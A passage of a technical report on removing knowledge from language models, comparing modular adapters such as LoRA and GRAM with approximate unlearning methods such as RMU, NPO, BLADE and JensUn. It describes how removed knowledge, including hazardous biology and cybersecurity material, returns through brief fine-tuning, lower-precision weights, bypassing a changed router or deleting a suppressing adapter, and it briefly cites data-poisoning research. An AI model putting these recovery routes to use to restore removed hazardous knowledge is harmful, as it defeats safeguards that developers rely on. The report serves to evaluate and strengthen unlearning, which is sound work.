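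Roland and colleagues needed a score that would be comparable across subjects and model sizes, and they used a measure called the compute ratio. They trained a baseline model on everything and recorded its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, as training went on. They then fitted a curve to the record:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Inverting the curve converts a loss into a number of steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 of its 10,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline.

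Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training steps. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model keeps 60% of the baseline's knowledge of virology. Even a model that has never read a virology paper predicts one fairly well from its general knowledge of English and science. A ratio of zero is therefore out of reach, and the right target for a removed subject is the score of the filtered model, which is the retrained reference here.

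On this measure, in models with 800 million weights, per-domain LoRA and GRAM both did about as well as data filtering on the core and on the subject they kept, and about as badly on the subjects they removed. Both used the same training compute as the baseline, while filtering used five times as much. With the virology module or adapter switched fully on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 for GRAM and 0.95 for LoRA.

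Roland and colleagues then ran a relearning test, which measures how quickly removed knowledge returns during a short fine-tuning run. They fine-tuned each model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each from a removed subject, about 1.3% of that subject's training data, until the model's predictions on other texts in the subject stopped improving. LoRA and GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering. MaxEnt looked successful before this test, but the fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

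A smaller version of the same comparison used models of 26 million weights and two million synthetic children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics treated as sensitive. The table gives compute ratios, including for a variant that fine-tunes a full copy of the base model for each topic.

| Method | Core topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
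| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Per-domain LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copy per topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA's lower scores on removed topics do not mean that it removed more than filtering did, because its base model was weaker at everything, including the core topics. All the single-run methods had the same training budget, and LoRA had to split its budget between the base model and the adapters, so the base trained on less text. The LoRA system should be compared with a model trained on the same reduced amount of core text, which is its own base.

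In one example, Roland and colleagues gave the models the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. One of the removed topics was alien encounters. With the module for that topic on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With it off, GRAM wrote that Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot. Both stories were plausible and contained no aliens, like a story from a model that had never read about them.

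The study also tested data filtering, LoRA and GRAM at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for the larger models. For all three methods, the gap between the removed subjects and the baseline grew with model size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which carries over to any subject, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material that general text cannot supply. LoRA and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, except for an unusually high GRAM score on the kept subject at 5 billion weights, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

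The larger models also resisted relearning better, but part of this improvement comes from the test setup. The relearning sample was always about half a million tokens, which was roughly 22% of one subject's training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Someone who kept a fixed share of the optimiser documents would have more text to relearn from as the compartment grew. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each, compared with three for each of the other sizes.

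### Why LoRA on a filtered base is exact and GRAM is not

Per-domain LoRA meets the conditions for exactness if the core text contains none of the sensitive material. The base model trained only on core text, and each adapter trained on core text and one subject, so only the virology adapter depends on the virology papers. Roland and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size using trial runs in which half of the score came from the four sensitive subjects, but this does not count as a failure under the convention that holds training settings fixed.

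In GRAM, information from virology papers can reach the shared weights, or core, in two ways. In the 800-million-weight experiment, each batch of virology papers had a 50% chance of updating the core as well as the virology module. The system also switched on a random module for one in five batches of general text, and the core learned while that module was running. When it was the virology module, the core adjusted to signals from weights that had trained on virology papers. The other three modules then trained alongside a core that had changed in both ways.

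Setting both probabilities to zero would close these two paths, but it makes the model less useful. Roland and colleagues varied them one at a time in the children's stories experiment. When updates from the sensitive topics never reached the core, the compute ratio was 0.90 on core topics and 0.88 on the kept topic. When the updates always reached it, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 1.04. But the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after relearning, so removal had almost stopped working. When the core never trained with a module switched on, its ratio was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on.

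GRAM therefore gives an approximation whose quality the operator can adjust, and its average loss is close to that of the filtered models. But an average could hide the failure that matters most to the laboratory. If the core learned the winning learning-rate schedule from one line of a memo in the optimiser compartment, the compartment would still look forgotten, because one well-predicted line among 40 million tokens would hardly change the average loss. With a LoRA adapter on a clean base, the laboratory can rule this out from the training record, without having to find a prompt that would reveal the schedule.

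GRAM has an advantage over LoRA and filtering when the labels are unreliable. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, it kept far more of the sensitive knowledge out of the core than either of the other methods did. Selective gradient masking, a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), also compared well with filtering in a test on biology articles.

### What separation costs

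Separate adapters work best one at a time, but some questions need more than one. An engineer with access to both the pipeline and architecture compartments might ask how the mix of training text should change for a new network design. The simplest approach is to load both adapters and add their corrections, but each adapter was trained as if it would be the only one loaded. If both make similar adjustments for technical writing, for example, the system would apply those adjustments twice.

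In the AdapterSwap experiments, loading only the adapter that the selector ranked first worked best. Averaging the top two raised Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8 and Gemma's from 3.1 to 588, a level at which Gemma's predictions were useless. This was a hard test for combining adapters, because each test page came from a single site and a second adapter had nothing relevant to add. Roland and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they loaded all four LoRA adapters at once. The LoRA model did worse in every category than with the virology adapter alone, whereas GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all its modules on. They do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

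The laboratory could train a third adapter on both compartments for engineers with access to both. Withdrawing either compartment would then mean deleting that adapter and training a replacement on the remaining documents. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of compartments, so the laboratory would have to choose which ones are worth training an adapter for.

An adapter's limited size can also restrict what it learns. Roland and colleagues gave each LoRA adapter about 10% as many weights as the base model's feed-forward networks and trained it briefly on only 40 million tokens per subject. They describe this setting as favourable for LoRA and warn that it may fall behind with more data or longer training. In the children's stories experiment, a fully fine-tuned model scored 1.03 on the kept topic, against 0.93 for LoRA. Fleshman and colleagues also found that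 adapters trained on smaller groups of pages tended to recall them better, probably because they had more weights per token. Dividing a large compartment among several adapters would improve recall but bring back the problem of combining them.

A narrow adapter can also make the model worse at other subjects while it is loaded. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained adapters for a model with nine billion weights on medical examination questions, then tested it on 57 general subjects. When the adapter's rank was below a threshold, performance fell evenly across subjects. Above that threshold, the losses depended on how close a subject was to medicine. The base weights do not change, so the damage disappears when the operator unloads the adapter. The laboratory's staff would notice it only while working with the optimiser compartment.

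FlexOlmo's experts have roughly 4.3 billion weights each, far more than LoRA adapters, so they give an estimate of how much separate training lowers performance when capacity is less of a constraint. Shi and colleagues compared their four-expert system with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together. The joint model averaged 51.5 on 24 tasks, against 47.8 for the separate experts with router tuning and 46.7 without it. However, the joint model used about twice as much compute. With the same compute as the separate experts and half the data, it averaged 46.3, slightly below them.

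Performance suffers far more without any shared base. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an earlier design in which each topic has its own expert of equal size and no central expert is always on. On the children's stories it scored 0.25 on the core topics and 0.18 on the kept topic, because each expert had to learn basic language from a small share of the data. Small compartments are practical only with a strong shared base, so the contents of that base matter a great deal for deletion.

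Nobody has tested these methods at the scale of the largest commercial models. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and do not know whether the trends continue beyond that. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models. The experiments also did not include post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and improve its answers using human ratings. Roland and colleagues say that post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation.

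In a LoRA system, whether post-training threatens exactness depends on the order of the steps. If the laboratory finishes post-training the base model on public data before it trains any adapters, the independence argument still applies. If it post-trains the base with the optimiser adapter loaded, the base weights adjust to that adapter's output, and deleting the adapter later will not remove the effect. Post-training the base on its own after the adapters exist is safe for deletion, but the adapters may then work less well because they were trained with different base weights.

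## How much does approximate unlearning remove, and does it last?

If the laboratory had not trained adapters but had fine-tuned a single model on the documents of all three compartments before the partnership ended, it would have no adapter to delete. Fine-tuning the public base model again on the other two compartments would remove the third exactly but would repeat most of the work. Approximate unlearning avoids this by training the finished model a little further, until it stops producing the joint results.

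### The training objectives

Xu and colleagues write most methods of this kind as one quantity that the further training makes as small as possible:

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

The forget loss L_f falls as the model reproduces less of the forget set. The retain loss L_r is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and Ω measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The constants λ_f, λ_r and γ weight these three terms. Methods differ mainly in their choice of L_f.

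Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Its forget loss is the log of the probability the model gives to the forget text, so reducing the loss makes the text less likely. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the training has no natural end. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model is trained towards a token, each step pushes the model's next-token scores by 2(1 − q), where q is the token's probability. The size of the push is the same when training away from the token. It is 0.2 when q is 90% and 1.98 when q is 1%, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model is already unlikely to produce.

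Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove facts about five historical events from a model with about three billion weights. Afterwards, the model could not answer any of the questions about those events, or any about related events that it was supposed to remember. Gradient difference, which adds a retain term, kept accuracy on the related questions at 46.8%, down from 60.1% before unlearning. But an automated judge that compared the resulting model's general answers with the original's gave it 0.22, where 0.5 means equally good.

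Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, was designed to fade out as forgetting proceeds. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a formula for its loss that simplifies to:

L_f = (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

Here ρ is the probability of a forget passage under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. At the start ρ is 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. As ρ falls, the push weakens to 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) of its original strength. For a 100-token passage with β = 0.1, once each token has become about 2.7 times less likely, ρ is e^−100 and the push is about a ten-thousandth of its original strength.

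Representation misdirection, or RMU, changes the model's internal signals and leaves its output probabilities to follow. For a chosen layer, let h(t) be the list of numbers that the layer produces for token t. The method picks a random direction u and a constant c, and uses the loss:

L_f = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

After this training, every token of an optimiser memo produces roughly the same meaningless signal, so the later layers receive little usable information. A retain term keeps the signals for other text close to those of the original model. A variant called Adaptive-RMU adjusts the size of the target signal during training.

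Entropy maximisation trains the model to be unsure of the next token. Entropy, written H, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, and its maximum is log V for a vocabulary of V tokens. MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM, is one such method. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) adds a stopping point by using max(0, τ log V − H) as the loss for each token, with τ between 0 and 1. If τ were 0.8 and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, the loss would reach zero once the model was as unsure as if it had to choose among about 4,000 equally likely tokens. BLADE also repairs the model on retain text before each forgetting step, and strengthens the protection of that text whenever the loss on it rises too far.

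### Why these methods come without a certificate

Approximate unlearning formally requires every outcome to be about as probable as it would be under the retrained reference, within the tolerances ε and δ. None of the objectives above includes that reference. Random internal signals and uniform probabilities over thousands of tokens were chosen to represent ignorance, but a model that had never trained on the optimiser documents would not produce them.

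Unlearning proofs for simpler models usually rely on a loss with a single lowest point. Removing some records shifts that point by a distance that can be bounded in advance, and adding enough random noise then hides the difference between the unlearned model and one retrained without those records. A language model's training loss has no single lowest point, and engineers stop training when the budget runs out, so nobody has a usable bound on the distance. Xu and colleagues add that a request may concern a fact or an ability whose source records nobody can identify. It is then unclear which records to leave out when retraining the model for comparison.

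On small benchmarks, researchers can retrain a reference model without the removed data and measure how much an unlearned model differs from it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After the removal of 1% of the authors, the retrained model gave the correct answers a probability score of 0.166, because it could still guess from general patterns, while BLADE's score was 0.002. The overlap in wording with the correct answers was 0.414 for the retrained model and 0.038 for BLADE. The researchers combined these two measures with one of retained ability into a summary score that rewards low recall, on which BLADE scored 0.808 and the retrained model 0.655. Because a method can outscore the retrained model, the summary score measures suppression and is a poor guide to how closely the method matches retraining. In the laboratory, a gap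 like the one between BLADE and the retrained model would itself hint at what had been removed.

### What returns after a little fine-tuning

A model that fails every question about the joint research may have lost that knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. The relearning test distinguishes these cases by briefly fine-tuning the model and questioning it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, carefully designed a version of the test that Xiao and colleagues describe and reuse. The tester splits the facts into groups of 80% and 20%, chosen so that knowing one group helps as little as possible in guessing the other. After unlearning both, the tester fine-tunes the model on the larger group and asks about the smaller one. Correct answers about the smaller group cannot have come from the fine-tuning, so those facts must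 have survived in the weights. Xiao and colleagues report that leading methods had recovery rates above 88% in these tests. For the laboratory, this would mean that someone with the unlearned model and most of the optimiser memos could recover much of the contents of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision could bring the knowledge back without any further training, for several of the methods then in use. Engineers routinely lower precision to make models cheaper to run. The knowledge likely returns because unlearning often moves each weight only slightly. If the low-precision format allows values 0.01 apart and unlearning moved a weight by 0.001, the old and new values round to the same number about nine times in ten.

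Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. They then fine-tuned 11 of the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set and measured how much accuracy returned.

The model unlearned with RMU regained 0.27 in accuracy, and the one unlearned with Adaptive-RMU regained 0.30, on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct. RMU had cut accuracy by 48% of its original value and Adaptive-RMU by 54%. Other methods had cut it by 55 to 59%, which reduced the model to guessing, or 0.25 on four-option questions. This implies an original accuracy of roughly 0.56 to 0.61, so both models regained more than nine-tenths of what they had lost.

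The 50 documents themselves evidently taught the model little that the test covered. Three other methods had barely changed the model, so it still had its original knowledge, and the same fine-tuning raised its accuracy by at most 0.006. This is evidence against the explanation that the documents simply taught the model the answers again.

Gradient ascent and gradient difference regained only 0 to 0.012 in relearning, but their models had collapsed. On ordinary encyclopedia text, their perplexity was hundreds to thousands of times that of the original model, and a model that can hardly predict English recovers little from so little retraining. A laboratory that chose its method by the relearning score alone would have picked the two that ruined the assistant. The settings may be partly responsible, because the retain term had a weight of 1 in these two methods and 50 in NPO.

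Ataee and Triantafillou detect collapse by measuring how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, before and after unlearning. They do this on the forget set, on related material that the model should keep, and on general text. With RMU, the sensitivity pattern shifted by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on related material and 0.24% on general text. With gradient ascent, it shifted most on general text, by 15.26%. RMU also cut accuracy on ordinary virology, college biology and computer security questions by 28%, so the 6.04% shift on related material reflects real damage. The laboratory's equivalent would be an assistant that had become worse at textbook optimisation.

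They ran the relearning test at a single strength and warn that a stronger test would recover more from every model. Their results therefore rank the methods but do not set an upper limit on what remains.

### Why the forgetting is often shallow

To look for the cause, Xiao and colleagues ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the internal signals in every layer, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the signals vary most and ranks them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed the signals mainly along these directions, and relearning reversed those changes, often by more than 90%. Changes along the minor directions were much more likely to survive relearning.

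Their theory, which treats the model as approximately linear during fine-tuning, gives the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along direction k, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it would have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The dominant directions are also common to many texts, so fine-tuning on some of the forget set shifts the signals for all of it. This would explain why facts the tester held back return along with the others.

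Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the signals before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They tested it on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with the 80/20 design, both alone and combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update. They used RMU and MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward networks to produce signals unrelated to their original ones. The original model scored 57.6%.

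| Method | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The bottom row shows a large improvement, and that model's general knowledge score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking, but adding it to CIR lowered accuracy by a further 7.2 and 5.6 points. CIR alone accounted for most of the gain for MLP Breaking (18.6 points) but less than half of it for RMU (4.1 points). Reshaping the loss therefore seems to help mainly when the weight updates also avoid the dominant directions.

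BLADE's unlearning seems to be shallow for a different reason. It resisted rephrased questions, standard jailbreak prompts and other attacks that only require sending text to the model, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that its performance degrades when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forget data. They think training changes the model only just enough to hide the data. The loss probably contributes, because it protects the rest of the model by no longer penalizing a token once the model's prediction looks uncertain.

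### A method whose forgetting mostly lasted

The best evidence that approximate unlearning can last comes from Singh and colleagues. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. It measures the distance to both targets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is at most log 2.

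JensUn's forget term exerts a push of size q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) on the next-token scores, where q is now the probability of the refusal token. The model hardly ever refuses at the start, and if q is 0.001, the push is about 0.007, whereas the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence gives about 2. The retain term exerts no push at first because the model has not yet changed, so with Kullback–Leibler divergence the forget term does heavy damage before the retain term can respond. In the experiments, JensUn's two terms stayed in balance, which allowed longer training without ruining the model.

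The test had 100 questions about lesser-known facts from five historical events, such as how many seconds into its flight the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. Each question was rephrased 15 times, and the rephrased versions were also asked after a few unrelated questions and answers. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every time. The unlearned models were then fine-tuned on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covers neighbouring events. The table gives results after 400 steps of unlearning, starting from a model that scored 76%.

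| Method | Answer quality (0.5 = original) | Forget questions answered (%) | After fine-tuning on unrelated data (%) | After fine-tuning on the retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.15 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| Kullback–Leibler to a refusal | 0.38 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 0.36 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 0.53 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn also held up when the fine-tuning used part of the forget set. After Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the facts about two of the five events, it correctly answered 5% of the questions about the other three, and 15% after five times as much training. In another test, they retrained on up to half of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials and recovered at most one of the remaining answers. Storing the weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision did not bring the facts back either, so quantisation does not reverse every unlearning method.

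An operator could easily miss this durability, because the less durable model scored slightly better on the ordinary forgetting test. After 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, the model answered none of the forget questions correctly, but fine-tuning on the retain set brought its accuracy back to 23%. After 400 steps, its accuracy was 1% before fine-tuning and 3% after.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a research compartment. The questions had short answers, such as a name or a date, and Singh and colleagues chose facts that the model held weakly. It gave each token of the correct answers an average probability of about 17%, compared with about 59% for a set of facts about celebrities. They tested models with up to eight billion weights.

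JensUn left 16.3% accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions and 6.1% on direct ones when the forget set was paragraphs about ten famous people, which is closer to a collection of documents. With 20 people and the same settings, accuracy rose to 20.4% and 16.9%. An optimiser compartment would contain far more than 20 people's biographies, and its most valuable content might be know-how that short questions can't test.

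### Models that route around the knowledge

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, found that standard unlearning methods for mixture-of-experts models often leave the knowledge in the experts that hold it and change the router to send questions about it to other experts. Because the router controls access to every expert, the forget loss produced stronger gradients there than in the experts, so training favored changing the router.

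The score compares the experts the model chose for retain-set text before and after unlearning. It is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. If a layer picks six experts for a token and unlearning replaces four of them, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. Standard methods scored between 0.21 and 0.45, so they also disrupted the routing of text unrelated to the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the knowledge remained by bypassing the changed router and sending questions through the original experts, which recovered 11% of it. A tester who can only send prompts would not detect this route.

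GRIP restricts changes to the router. An expert's score is the product of its router row and the token's signal, so changing the row in a direction perpendicular to the signal leaves the score unchanged. For each expert, GRIP allows only changes that are perpendicular to the signals of the retain text that used that expert. For other retain text, the expert's score may rise, but not enough to displace an expert already chosen. The experts' weights can still change, so the forgetting has to happen there. In tests on models with 14.3 and 30 billion weights, the routing score rose to at least 0.94 and recovery through the original experts fell to 3%.

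GRIP enforces its limits on samples of the retain text, because checking all of it at every step would take too much computing, so it preserves routing in practice but does not guarantee it. It also does not address relearning. The relearning tests used different models and questions, but the gap between their recovery rates and 11% suggests that routing explains only part of what survives unlearning.

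Unlike FlexOlmo, a jointly trained model does not confine the optimiser research to one expert. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier method, which updated only the most relevant expert, left knowledge in the others.

### Adapters that suppress knowledge

Many unlearning methods store their result as an adapter that hides the optimiser research, which remains in the base model. Deleting that adapter brings the research back, unlike in the compartment system, where the base model lacks the research and the adapter supplies it.

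UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the original model frozen and inserts a small adapter matrix, U, after the feed-forward network in certain layers. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The method then adjusts U to move signals from forget text towards the opposite of the signals that would produce the original answers, using directions that retain text hardly occupies. Wang and colleagues state that removing U restores the original computation. They present this as an advantage, as do Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, who point out that disabling BLADE's adapter keeps the original model intact and makes it easy to undo a mistake.

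Unlearning adapters are common. In the TRIAGE experiments, 11 of the 12 methods produced LoRA adapters, and the other produced a small module that adds 20 artificial tokens to the prompt. These files could be stored in the same folder and format as the compartment adapters. If an engineer deleted every file labelled "optimiser" after the partnership ended, deleting the compartment adapter would correctly revoke access, but deleting the unlearning adapter would undo the removal.

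The frozen base model also still contains all the research, which is available to anyone who loads the model without the adapter, including a thief who copies only the base weights or a colleague who starts a new project from them. A laboratory that relies on a suppressing adapter therefore has to protect the base model as closely as the documents and load the adapter every time the model runs. The lineage record should state whether each adapter adds or hides knowledge.

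### Where approximate unlearning is enough

A laboratory can apply approximate unlearning to a finished model without having sorted its training documents, and can target a fact without knowing which documents the model learned it from. The method also takes little computing. Ataee and Triantafillou's runs took 10 to 15 minutes each on three graphics processors, and a JensUn run on the historical questions took about 15 minutes on two.

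Some unlearning methods degrade more than others when removals are repeated. In a test with BBC news articles, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made four successive removals from the same model. BLADE's combined score for forgetting and retained knowledge stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. The strongest competing method started higher, at 0.58, but fell to 0.02 after two removals. A laboratory that expects several partnerships to end should therefore test a method on a sequence of removals before relying on it.

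Whether shallow forgetting matters depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. Most of the laboratory's staff use the assistant through a chat window, where they can rephrase a question or try a known jailbreak but cannot fine-tune the model, change its router or remove an adapter. For these users, a method that resists repeated questioning may be enough, for instance when an engineer moves to another team and should no longer get optimiser answers from a shared model. Such a method can also reduce exposure while the laboratory trains a clean replacement.

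The contract with the former partner is more demanding because it binds the laboratory itself. The laboratory's engineers hold the weights and can fine-tune them at any time, possibly on documents close enough to the joint research to restore some of it unintentionally. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, even fine-tuning on unrelated data restored more than half of the forgotten answers for two of the four unlearning methods.

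## What if the shared base model already holds the knowledge?

After the laboratory deletes the optimiser adapter, an engineer might ask the base model about the joint research with no adapter loaded. If the base model answers correctly, it learned the answer from its own training text, and deleting the adapter does not remove that knowledge.

An adapter mainly stores knowledge that its base model lacked, because training makes large updates for words that the frozen base does not expect and very small ones for words it already predicts with confidence. Deleting the adapter therefore removes only what it added. GRAM, which directs each subject into its own removable module, shows a similar pattern. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module, loss rose mainly on a small number of tokens specific to that subject.

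### How a compartment's knowledge reaches the base

The laboratory's base model has so far trained only on public text. In practice, the laboratory might also train it on general internal material, such as wiki pages and code, to teach it internal vocabulary and coding style. If an engineer had copied the winning optimiser settings into a shared code repository, the base model would then train on them. Nobody would think to leave that code out, because it wasn't filed under the optimiser compartment.

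Sorting whole documents by subject misses cases like this. *Beyond Data Filtering* points out that unwanted content often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, and that automatic classifiers make many mistakes, both missing unwanted documents and flagging harmless ones. It cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If the laboratory used a classifier with the same rates on a million general documents, 10,000 of which mentioned the joint research, it would remove about 22,300 documents, including roughly 12,500 harmless ones, and miss 200.

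Those 200 documents may matter more as models grow. The same paper cites research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to change a model's behaviour. In that research, the number needed stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. If stray optimiser memos act the same way, a larger base model needs a more accurate filter, because a filter that misses a fixed percentage lets through more documents as the collection grows.

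Even when every document is filed correctly, knowledge can also reach the shared weights through gradients if the laboratory trains them together with a compartment's weights. GRAM deliberately trains both on some batches of sensitive text, which improves the model but makes removal less effective. Shi and colleagues avoided joint training in FlexOlmo by freezing the public model before any data owner trained an expert.

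Public sources can contain most of an idea that a compartment treats as secret. Roland and colleagues, for example, published a formula for the peak learning rate of a model with N weights, fitted to runs at four sizes:

learning rate = 0.311 × N^(−0.308)

The published formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00032 for a model with five billion weights. If the joint research had found that 0.00029 works better at that size, the partner's contribution would be to lower a publicly available number by about a tenth. A base model trained on public papers might have learned the formula, in which case it would still recommend a learning rate close to the secret one after the adapter was deleted.

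Deleting the adapter is still exact if the base model learned the knowledge from public papers, because a reference model retrained without the compartment's data would have trained on the same papers. It is inexact if the base model also trained on a copy of the compartment's optimiser settings in the shared repository, which the reference model would not have trained on. An engineer who can only query the model may be unable to tell which of the two sources a good answer came from.

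### What half-labelled data did to each method

Roland and colleagues measured what happens when sensitive documents end up in the general data. They trained 400-million-weight models on the same mixture of general text and four sensitive subjects as before, but removed the labels from half of the training data. They ran each method three times, then tested the models with every module or adapter switched off.

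Data filtering and per-domain LoRA both have to treat unlabelled text as general text. The LoRA base model therefore trained on the unlabelled half of the sensitive material, roughly 10 million tokens per subject, and the adapters trained only on the labelled half. On an unlabelled batch, GRAM runs and updates the core and all four modules together.

After the removal, the compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering, 0.85 for LoRA and 0.60 for GRAM. A ratio of 0.85 means that the model still predicted those subjects as well as the unfiltered baseline did after 85% of its training. The target is again the score of a properly filtered model. A separate run at 200 million weights gives a rough estimate of that score, since LoRA had all the labels there and scored 0.61 on the removed subjects. By that estimate, leaving half of the sensitive text in the base moved the score about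 three-fifths of the way from that of a properly filtered model to that of a model trained on everything.

Filtering and LoRA scored the same because a LoRA system without its adapters is a filtered model, and here the filter had missed half of the documents. An operator who destroyed every copy of every adapter would still have had a model that scored 0.85. The deletion would have exactly removed the influence of the labelled documents, but not that of the documents the filter missed.

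GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a compute ratio of 0.96 against 0.99 for the other methods. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink each GRAM module for this test, from 10% of the size of the baseline's feed-forward networks to 1.25%. All three methods scored higher on general text than a perfectly filtered model, which reached 0.92, probably because skills learned from the stray specialist documents carried over.

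### Absorption

Roland and colleagues propose that GRAM's advantage comes from an effect called absorption. Labelled virology papers first train the virology module to respond to virology. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, that module is already active and useful, so much of the update goes to it instead of the core. Removing the module then also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled papers. The researchers say they do not know whether this hypothesis would hold up under direct investigation.

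The best evidence for absorption comes from *Beyond Data Filtering*, which tests selective gradient masking, or SGTM. This method reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward units in each layer for the material to be removed, and treats training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as sensitive, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled as general, the reserved weights are set to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
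- For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

When training ends, the operator sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The researchers first trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward units out of 2,048 in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, they hid the labels of some of the Spanish stories.

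They then measured how much Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish to find how the loss on Spanish text depended on the number of Spanish tokens. For each SGTM model, they found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, and divided that by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model had trained on. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model had trained on 144 million of these tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. By this definition, data filtering always has 100% leakage.

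Leakage also fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights. But even a small percentage can be too much for a trade secret, because the equivalent of 965,000 tokens is several novels' worth of text and the laboratory's most valuable result might fit on one page.

To look for absorption directly, the researchers gave a trained SGTM model Spanish and English stories without masking and measured how much each would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. The Spanish updates fell mainly on the reserved weights, as the hypothesis predicts. For the other weights, the updates from both languages were similar in size, with the English ones slightly larger. Since very little Spanish leaked into these other weights, update size alone cannot explain the result, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

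### SGTM on an encyclopedia

The second experiment used real labelling errors. The researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's topic classifier for the labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

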